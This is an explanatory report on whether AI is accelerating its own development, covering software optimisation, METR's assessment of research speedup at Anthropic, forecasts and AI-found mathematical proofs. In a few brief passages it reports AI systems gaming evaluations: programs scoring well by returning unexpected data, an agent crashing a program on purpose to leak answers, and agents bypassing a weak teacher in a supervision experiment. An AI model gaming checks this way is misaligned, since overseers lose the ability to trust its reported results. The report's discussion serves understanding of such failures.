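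AI finds much smaller gains in code that people have already tuned, as in METR's NanoGPT test. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent change his own training script. After each change, the agent trained a small model for five minutes and kept the change only if the model improved. About 20 of 700 changes were kept, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also worked on a model with twice as many layers. A company's main training code is probably more like Karpathy's script and the NanoGPT recipe than Anthropic's test program.

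### Practising on planted bugs

Self-play for software engineering improves the model itself through reinforcement learning. One copy of a model plants a bug in a working program, and another copy tries to repair it. For example, the first copy might change a calendar program so that it mishandles leap years and fails a test it used to pass. The second copy earns a reward if all the tests pass again.

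Any working program with good tests can supply many such exercises, and nobody has to write the bug reports. Unlike some other self-made exercises, planted bugs are certain to be fixable, because the original program is a solution. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with self-written coding tasks, the most useful bugs are the ones the second copy repairs only some of the time.

Planted bugs may still make poor training exercises. The copy of the model that plants them could learn to produce convoluted errors that no programmer would make, much as Bailey and colleagues' system learned to write convoluted theorems. Every exercise also starts from a working program, so the model learns to repair programs better than it learns to design them.

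### Large tasks that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2026 that AI is far better at software tasks that need few new ideas and can be checked easily and with few resources than at other software work. One example is building a replacement for an existing program that has to behave in the same way. In the spring, he tentatively put the time horizon of the best public models on such tasks at between a month and several years, which he thought was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the work of an AI company, he thought their horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's.

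Greenblatt's explanation is that an AI can write a large set of tests and then keep working until the program passes them. Poor decisions do less damage because a failed test shows what to fix next. He gave agents an hour or two's worth of written guidance on each of two large software projects, and they completed what he judged to be three to twelve months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On an AI research task where people had already found most of the easy improvements, the same method produced only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress.

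One reply was that these projects are less impressive than their length suggests, because they are easy to break into small pieces. Suppose a company hired a large team to rebuild a program and replaced every member after a few days. Each newcomer could pick a failing test, look up how the original program behaves and fix that one problem. The team might well finish, although nobody did more than a few days' work. By this measure, the models' time horizon could be a few days or a week. Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely, but pointed out that AI able to work this way could still speed up AI research a lot.

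Researchers could test the two explanations with tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide, such as programs in which many processes run at once and a change to one affects all the others. If AI did nearly as well on these, easy checking would be the main reason for its success. If it did much worse, the reply would be right.

The share of AI research that resembles these projects matters more for self-improvement. Greenblatt thinks that infrastructure and efficiency work come fairly close, but that most research either needs expensive experiments or depends on judgement. He expects that extreme skill at easily checked tasks would speed up AI companies moderately until something else held them back.

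### What tests miss

Tests check what a program does now and reveal little about how hard it will be to change later. Suppose two billing programs pass the same tests, but one calculates tax in a single place and the other in twelve. When the tax rules change, the second program needs twelve edits, and missing one creates a bug. A loop that selects programs by their test results cannot favour the better design.

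The problem is worse for an agent that edits itself, because its descendants inherit any badly designed code it writes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee maintainable code. Their main runs made only 24 edits, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's made 80. Both may be too few for bad design to slow the agents down.

AI can do some of the checking that tests leave out. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. A retrospective analysis found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and a successful session does not show that the code will be easy to maintain.

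Some programs pass tests without doing the job. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has produced programs that scored highly by returning an unexpected type of data. In another benchmark, an agent built a program that crashed on purpose so that the error messages would reveal the correct answers. One defence is to hide part of the evaluation. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the self-improving system AIDE² accepts a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation.

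A well-designed program that does what it claims to do may still not be worth writing. AlphaEvolve's users have to decide what to optimise and how to score it. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a project on kernels for AI chips in which people also set the rules for accepting a change and switched to a different family of models when progress stalled. Easier coding can make these choices harder because it creates more options. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

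### Whether software can sustain its own improvement

Software shows a net gain more clearly than most fields. The savings from AlphaEvolve are large and easy to measure, and even self-editing agents can be cheap. Liu and colleagues' Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight AI chips, which would cost roughly $1,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The resulting scaffolding also worked with other models. For ordinary programming, the gain is less certain because some costs may appear only during maintenance.

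No published result shows that software has reached self-sustaining acceleration. A fixed model limits the gains from scaffolding, and a faster kernel shortens only the part of training spent running it. Self-play changes the weights, but people still design the training method.

The best argument that software could make AI progress self-sustaining is that AI research may be mostly engineering. Clark argues that the field usually advances when researchers make a system larger, find out what breaks and fix it, and that radically new ideas are rare. If he is right, better coding could speed up most of the work of building the next model, and the feedback would be much stronger than AlphaEvolve's 1%. Greenblatt thinks most research depends on judgement or expensive experiments, in which case the feedback would be much weaker.

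Greenblatt's view fits the evidence better, since AI's gains have been smallest on code that people had already optimised. AI will probably make its first large, measurable contribution to its own development in software, but software gains are unlikely to sustain the loop without progress in choosing and interpreting experiments. A company could test this by applying Sunehag's comparison of model generations to its training code. If the percentage saved held steady or rose over several generations, even as the easy improvements ran out, the case for a loop driven by software would be much stronger.

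## AI research

Better software speeds up AI progress only as far as it speeds up AI research, so the feedback loop in this field matters most. A model that improves at AI research, unlike one that improves only at chess, can shorten the wait for its successor, which may then be better at research and other tasks. No company has closed this loop. People still choose research directions and approve the results, but AI does far more of the work in between than it did at the start of 2026.

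### The parts of the job

Measuring how much of AI research has been automated requires a list of what AI researchers do. Economists usually take such lists from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its closest entry to an AI researcher is so broad that it covers almost anything done on a computer. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks, grouped into the six phases that OpenAI later used in its own account of AI research. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times, and rated how much of each resulting task current AI can do.

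| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises |
| 5 | Completes the task with little or no human involvement |

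The taxonomy does not rate how easily a machine could check each result, but Wei's conditions for easy verification suggest a rough order.

| Phase | Example | Can a machine check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to work on | Choosing which project gets the next block of chips | Hardly, since nobody sees how the rejected project would have gone |
| Designing | Planning an experiment that separates two explanations | Partly |
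| Building | Writing the code for the experiment | Mostly, with tests |
| Running | Catching a failing training run and restoring it | Mostly, since the run recovers or it doesn't |
| Analysing | Telling a real gain from noise | Partly, by repeating the experiment |
| Communicating | Summarising the findings for colleagues | Hardly |

Building and running experiments, which come in the middle of the research cycle, are easy to check. AI could therefore take over most of that work while people still make nearly all the decisions about what to pursue.

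Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and sees a deeper problem with using them to forecast, because nobody knows which tasks AI must master before progress takes off. Some tasks may not matter; a group of AI systems might never need to write each other memos, for example. AI could also make progress by methods very different from human research, which a list based on human work would miss.

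### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure themselves

Anthropic tracks a measure close to the fourth level of this scale. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

The speed of the rise is more informative than the level. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the level may be biased, but a constant bias could not make a flat trend steep. The measure does not show which quarter of the work Claude leads. If that quarter is mostly building and running experiments, the other three quarters could be much harder to hand over.

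In its September account, OpenAI similarly reports that agents were doing more of every kind of research activity but still very little high-level planning. Using OpenAI's data on real research tasks, Naam finds that the length of task the company's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's time-horizon trend or the AI 2027 scenario would have predicted.

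### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measures like these show how much work AI does, but not whether a company's models improve faster as a result. METR investigated that question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

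METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

Three of the newest models were unreleased and finished training between July and October. They are important to the result because, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

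The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, both of which make a large difference. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
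| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |

METR thought most of the alternative assumptions in the second row fit the data about as well as its own. The last row is the view of most of the team and applies only to well-specified tasks. METR warns that the true gain could be smaller, because the index mostly covers work that is easy to check, or larger, because the index has sometimes lagged behind what models could do in practice.

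Staff reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By Greenblatt's rough formula, given earlier, a twelvefold speedup of every researcher would make research almost four times as fast with the same computing power. That is above the top of METR's range, so either staff overestimated their gains or the time saved speeds up research less than the formula assumes.

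AI still provides nearly all of this help by assisting people. Staff told METR that this is the main way AI speeds up research, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). An AI that leads a quarter of the work may therefore lead few of the most important steps.

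METR also looked at whether limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It found no significant limits, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it learned more.

### What Anthropic left out

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he argues that the details are commercially valuable and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That is a real drawback of publishing the details, but withholding them leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's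 own account, has several plausible readings.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public statements lagged behind its private ones. Brinsa recounts that the company's public risk report in August described a speedup from AI that was significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

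Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, so twice that rate could be less than twice the company's fastest earlier rate.

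### How METR inferred the cause

METR estimates that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. If the pace rose from 15 to 29 points a year, AI would have added about 11 of the extra 14 points, enough on its own to make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

In the part of its reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish, METR argued mostly by elimination. It first compared the speedup with the growth of Anthropic's training computation, which had not accelerated enough to explain the change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR thought a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but could not explain why it had lasted.

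One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. One would expect AI help to speed up research this way, but the account doesn't show how much of the total speedup came from the extra experiments. Another researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure for AI's share of the speedup.

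An argument by elimination can fail if it misses a cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a missed cause that fits the public data well. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were still too weak to explain that speedup. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

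The objection is serious because OpenAI's faster pace lasted. A better training method can evidently speed up progress for a long time, so the duration of Anthropic's speedup is weak evidence that AI help caused it. METR does allow that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. But if those causes have since faded while the overall pace stayed about the same, AI help must have grown at just the right rate to replace them. Such a coincidence is possible, but it would be unnecessary if some growth rates had risen again recently. METR saw signs that they had, though the public cannot inspect that evidence.

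A change in model size could also make steady progress look like a new trend. Mythos was a new, larger family of models. dprkay fitted METR's published chart with a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, a smaller speedup than METR's headline figure. Anthropic's own analysis partly supports the jump. Mythos Preview was almost six points above the earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, a later release in the older family, was only one point above it.

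Anthropic could test the cause directly by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the rest. METR had trouble with its trials of software developers because many refused to work without AI. In this test, every team would still have the previous model, so fewer people would object. The comparison would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but the feedback loop depends on that gain.

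### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup in its AI progress. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

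Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI now does much of the work behind each advance while other sources of progress have weakened, leaving the total rate unchanged. Otherwise, either the company's view has changed or Kavukcuoglu was speaking loosely. The October figures are better evidence because they come from a measurement.

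AI writes most of the code at both this company and Anthropic, but they report very different effects on progress, so the volume of AI-written code is a poor guide to acceleration. The difference may come from how each company uses its agents, how its index works, or whether it adopted a new training method during the period. Outsiders cannot yet tell which, because neither company has published enough data to compare them on one scale.

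### Two loops on a small scale

Company-wide figures mix the contributions of thousands of people and agents. Smaller experiments show more clearly what AI can do when people step back.

A-Evolve-Training, the system described earlier that ran its own training experiments on a language model, did much of the designing, running and analysing in Epoch AI's list, after people had decided what to work on and how to measure success. It nearly tied with the best human entry, which suggests that AI can do these steps about as well as strong human competitors when the problem is well defined. To complete the larger self-improvement loop, the newly trained model would also have to run the next experiments better than the system that produced it.

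Anthropic described a more open-ended attempt in April 2026. The problem, from AI safety research, was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, since people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a strong model learns from the imperfect answers of a weak "teacher". The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

*PGR* = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

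Here *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *C* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers, and *S* is its accuracy when trained on the teacher's answers. If *W* is 60%, *C* is 80% and *S* is 75%, the method recovers three quarters of the gap between *W* and *C*.

Anthropic's researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each could run code, share findings with the others on a forum, and submit its attempts to a server for scoring. They recovered 97% of the gap after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour.

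On that measure, the net gain is very large, but much of it did not carry over to other settings. The best method worked well on new mathematics problems but less well on new coding problems. When Anthropic applied it to the training of Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, the improvement was not statistically significant. The agents also found shortcuts. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose that answer, which bypassed the weak teacher. People had to notice this and discard the result.

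Both experiments depended on an automatic score that people had designed in advance. Such a score lets agents try hundreds of ideas for what a few days of a researcher's time costs. Otherwise, people at the company have to judge whether the ideas are good. The failure on Sonnet 4 suggests that even when the score is good, methods can do well on it without helping at full scale.

### The time horizon in November

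In METR's report of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizons of public models were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025. On most of METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

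A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. If the trend continued until November 2027, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

Models remained weaker at judgement. METR's staff found none of the results from the evaluation-design task useful, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

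The gap between test tasks and company work is also large. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour internal research tasks on their own, which suggests a horizon of about three hours or less on such work. METR's figure is about nine times that, at 27 hours, though the comparison is rough. A tenfold increase by late 2027 would let agents handle most of a week's work if the starting point is three hours, or a sizeable project if it is 27. Whether AI can run research by then depends heavily on which starting point is right.

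### Gain, acceleration or a self-sustaining loop

AI help at the leading laboratories almost certainly produces a net gain. In the 800-hour experiment, the agents cost less than a small team and did far better on the chosen measure, and companies with detailed cost data keep spending more on agents. A company could misjudge the gain for a while, but METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up without a matching increase in the growth of training computation, which makes a large hidden loss unlikely.

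Progress at Anthropic has probably also accelerated, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The pace is higher than before in every variation of METR's analysis, though in one case only by a tenth. It is plausible that AI caused most of the increase, but this is much less certain, because the late benefit from reinforcement learning could explain a good part of it. Progress at Google DeepMind has been steady, which suggests that the effect is not yet industry-wide.

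Nothing published so far shows self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to keep speeding up without growing outside inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but the computation was still growing. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each unit of the natural logarithm of training computation adds about 6.5 index points. As a rough estimate, if Anthropic's training computation grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, that growth alone would add nearly 8 points a year. Other improvements would then account for about 21 of the current 29 points a year, compared with about 7 of the earlier 15.

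These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic's index may not match Epoch AI's and its computing figures are secret. On this split, better algorithms and training methods would be adding to capability about three times as fast as before, a larger change than the headline suggests. But if the company stopped adding chips, its annual gain would immediately fall by 8 points, and its researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips for experiments. The remaining 21 points a year might then grow or shrink. The earlier calibration suggests that they would shrink, because the productivity gain per index point was about 9% and self-sustaining acceleration required 15%. That calibration does not cover the unreleased models of the past few months.

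One year of data at the faster pace, from a handful of models, is too little to tell with any confidence whether the pace doubled once or will keep increasing.

### Forecasts of automated research

METR's assessment surprised people who had studied the question closely, and forecasts changed quickly afterwards. According to the newsletter thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

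On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development considerably. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If each better model speeds up work on the next, even a small speedup now would soon become much larger, so evidence that it is already large implies that later stages will arrive sooner.

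Cotra explains how much this reasoning depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the feedback is strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, which the evidence from Anthropic cannot yet establish. Benjamin Todd, in a comment quoted by thezvi, instead extends Anthropic's measure of Claude's share of the work. By that method, Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. However, a trend in shares can bend sharply as it nears 100%, when AI has finished the easily checked tasks and only has to learn how to choose research directions.

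Clark puts the chance of fully autonomous self-improvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%, according to Mentat, a website that reviews AI research. He argues that AI's engineering skill is growing steadily and that AI advances mostly through engineering, with few radically new ideas. His forecast therefore does not require AI to become a brilliant theorist. Clark co-founded a company that stands to gain if people believe its models are powerful, but he has also argued for a way to slow development down, which would not obviously serve that interest. OpenAI similarly aims to build an AI researcher that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

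Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, expects real self-improvement to require better hardware and exhaustive testing in the world, so he would not count most of these milestones. His objection is more about what happens after AI research is automated than about when that will happen. A company could replace all its researchers with AI in 2027 and still have to wait years for new chip factories.

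Naam's challenge bears more directly on the dates. He argues that the forecasts extend trends from tidy benchmark tasks, while internal data from OpenAI and Google show slower progress on messy research work. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so he makes little use of its data. His case is therefore weakest for the company where METR found the clearest acceleration. His case is strong against forecasts that treat the METR horizon as a measure of real research. If success on OpenAI's internal tasks rises as quickly in 2027 as the METR horizon has, his case will be much weaker. If it rises only slowly while benchmark scores climb, the AI Futures Project's dates will be too early.

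## Mathematics

In 2026 AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and machines checked many of the proofs. Mathematics still has no self-sustaining loop, which suggests that plentiful output and easy checking are not enough to create one. A theorem helps AI improve only if it makes the next model better, and it speeds up mathematics only if it makes later theorems easier to find.

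### What a proof checker guarantees

AI companies usually release checkable proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people or models write both a theorem and its proof as code. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*, a large program called the elaborator expands the author's shortcuts into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. For example, an author can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and their sum as 2(*a* + *b*). If the author wrote 2(*ab*) by mistake, the kernel would reject the step.

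The kernel checks whatever the elaborator produces, so a bug in the elaborator cannot let a false proof through as long as the kernel is correct. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

Lean does not guarantee that the theorem is the one its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistypes the condition as "above 2 and below 2". No number meets that condition, so the statement is true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

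Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks four questions about any proof "checked in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes on all four, Xataka reports. The statement takes one line and was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, so the proof's author could not have misstated it. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

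OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as both a written paper and Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. In one lemma, the code proves a weaker statement than the one in the paper, so Lean has not checked the argument as the paper presents it. Hansen still thinks that the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

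A correct proof can also fail to answer the original question. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, exists mathematically, which is part of another prize problem. The mathematician Peter Woit points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official problem description explicitly excludes this form unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory.

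### AlphaProof, step by step

A proof checker gives a self-training loop an almost perfect reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof showed how far this could go when, together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the method, which has four main steps:

1. People had written too few problems in Lean to train on. A version of Gemini translated about a million ordinary problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, and the resulting collection had about 80 million formal problems.
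2. AlphaProof searches for a proof of each one. A neural network suggests possible next steps, Lean shows what remains to be proved after each, and the search continues along the most promising branches.
3. Every proof that Lean accepts becomes training material. The network gets better at suggesting steps, so the next round of search reaches harder problems.
4. If a problem still resists, AlphaProof generates many variants of it, trains on those and the original, and tries again.

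An easier variant of a problem might require only a weaker bound or cover only even numbers. Its proof often contains a trick that also works on the full problem.

Translation errors do limited damage here because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and Lean can still correctly check an attempted proof of it. In the competition, the exact statement mattered, so people translated the problems by hand.

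The choice of practice problems matters too. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a smaller system that also uses the result of Lean's proof check as its reward. Its developers kept only the problems the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts, which excluded those that were too easy or too hard.

Loops of this kind have made AI systems so good at competition mathematics that it has little use left as a test. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by April 2026 two systems had each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for American undergraduates. But people designed AlphaProof's translator, search procedure and learning rule, and the loop does not change any of them.

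### Learning to check proofs written in words

Mathematicians still write most proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot grade. The Chinese company DeepSeek addressed this in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that learns to check proofs as well as write them.

Experts first scored a set of machine-written proofs as sound (1), sound apart from small gaps (0.5) or seriously flawed (0). DeepSeek trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. A verifier can get the score right while inventing the faults, so the company trained a second checker to judge whether the faults were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores to train a prover. The prover had to grade its own proofs and received a higher reward for reporting a fault than for presenting a flawed proof as sound.

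As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. DeepSeek then ran the verifier many times on each new proof, kept the faults that repeated checks confirmed, and trained the verifier on the results. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced the human experts. The finished model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems. When allowed a large number of attempts and checks, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

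In this loop the verifier improves along with the prover, whereas Lean stays the same. But the verifier is less reliable than Lean, so if it misses a mistake, the flawed proof enters training as a success. DeepSeek also tested the method mostly on competition problems, where a complete proof takes a page or two and experts can easily settle a disputed score.

### What people contributed to the results of 2026

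The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the company's GPT-6 Astra model needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

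People directed the research. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a proof that flows can break down. They also set easier problems, including the same question for a fluid without friction, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. After seeing this result, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other prize problems and gave them the solution to the frictionless problem. They later used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

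Humans also did much of the mathematical groundwork. Scientific American traces the idea of using the outside force to make the equations break down to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had taken it further with the help of Anthropic's models and solved a frictionless version in August. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. It also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to train its models.

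Four weeks later, people contributed much less. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt instructing it to find a full solution even if the problem was open. If each group answers one problem, the model produced published results for about 9% of the problems. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Even if every failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the total is only about 32 hours for each group.

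People still chose the procedure and made exceptions to it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions. People also edited the write-up of one of them, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 more. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. In November the Xena Project, which Buzzard founded, put the share of papers with checkable code at about 45%.

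The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Lean's developers and the Mathlib community certified it the next day.

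Alpöge supplied the opening idea. In a note that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes a simpler setting in which two very different ideas combined to give an easy proof of a related theorem. He steered the work towards a similar situation for the Riemann hypothesis, and from there Claude "far outpaced" him. The earlier proof uses a notion of multiplicity that has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude astonished Alpöge by proposing a chain of √*X* links for a sum of length *X*.

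These results leave little doubt that AI has sped up the solving of famous problems. METR's note on discoveries found only weak evidence of this, though it dates from August. But the companies used stronger general models and a lot of computing power, so the speedup does not show that progress in mathematics is now self-sustaining.

### Results that make later proofs cheaper

In a self-sustaining loop, each theorem would have to save enough work on later ones to offset their growing difficulty. Suppose a general lemma takes 100 hours of computing to prove and saves five hours in every proof that uses it. It takes twenty uses to recover the 100 hours. If AI moves on to unrelated problems after three uses, the lemma has saved only 15 hours, and most of the effort was wasted even though the lemma is correct.

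The Navier–Stokes project contains one clear case of reuse, because the agents who found the solution had the frictionless result to work from. Reuse is less clear in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven share of the function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2% in August. OpenAI's partial result followed in October. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, found many familiar ideas in the October proof but, at first glance, completely different ones in the November proof. The earlier results may therefore have contributed little to the last one.

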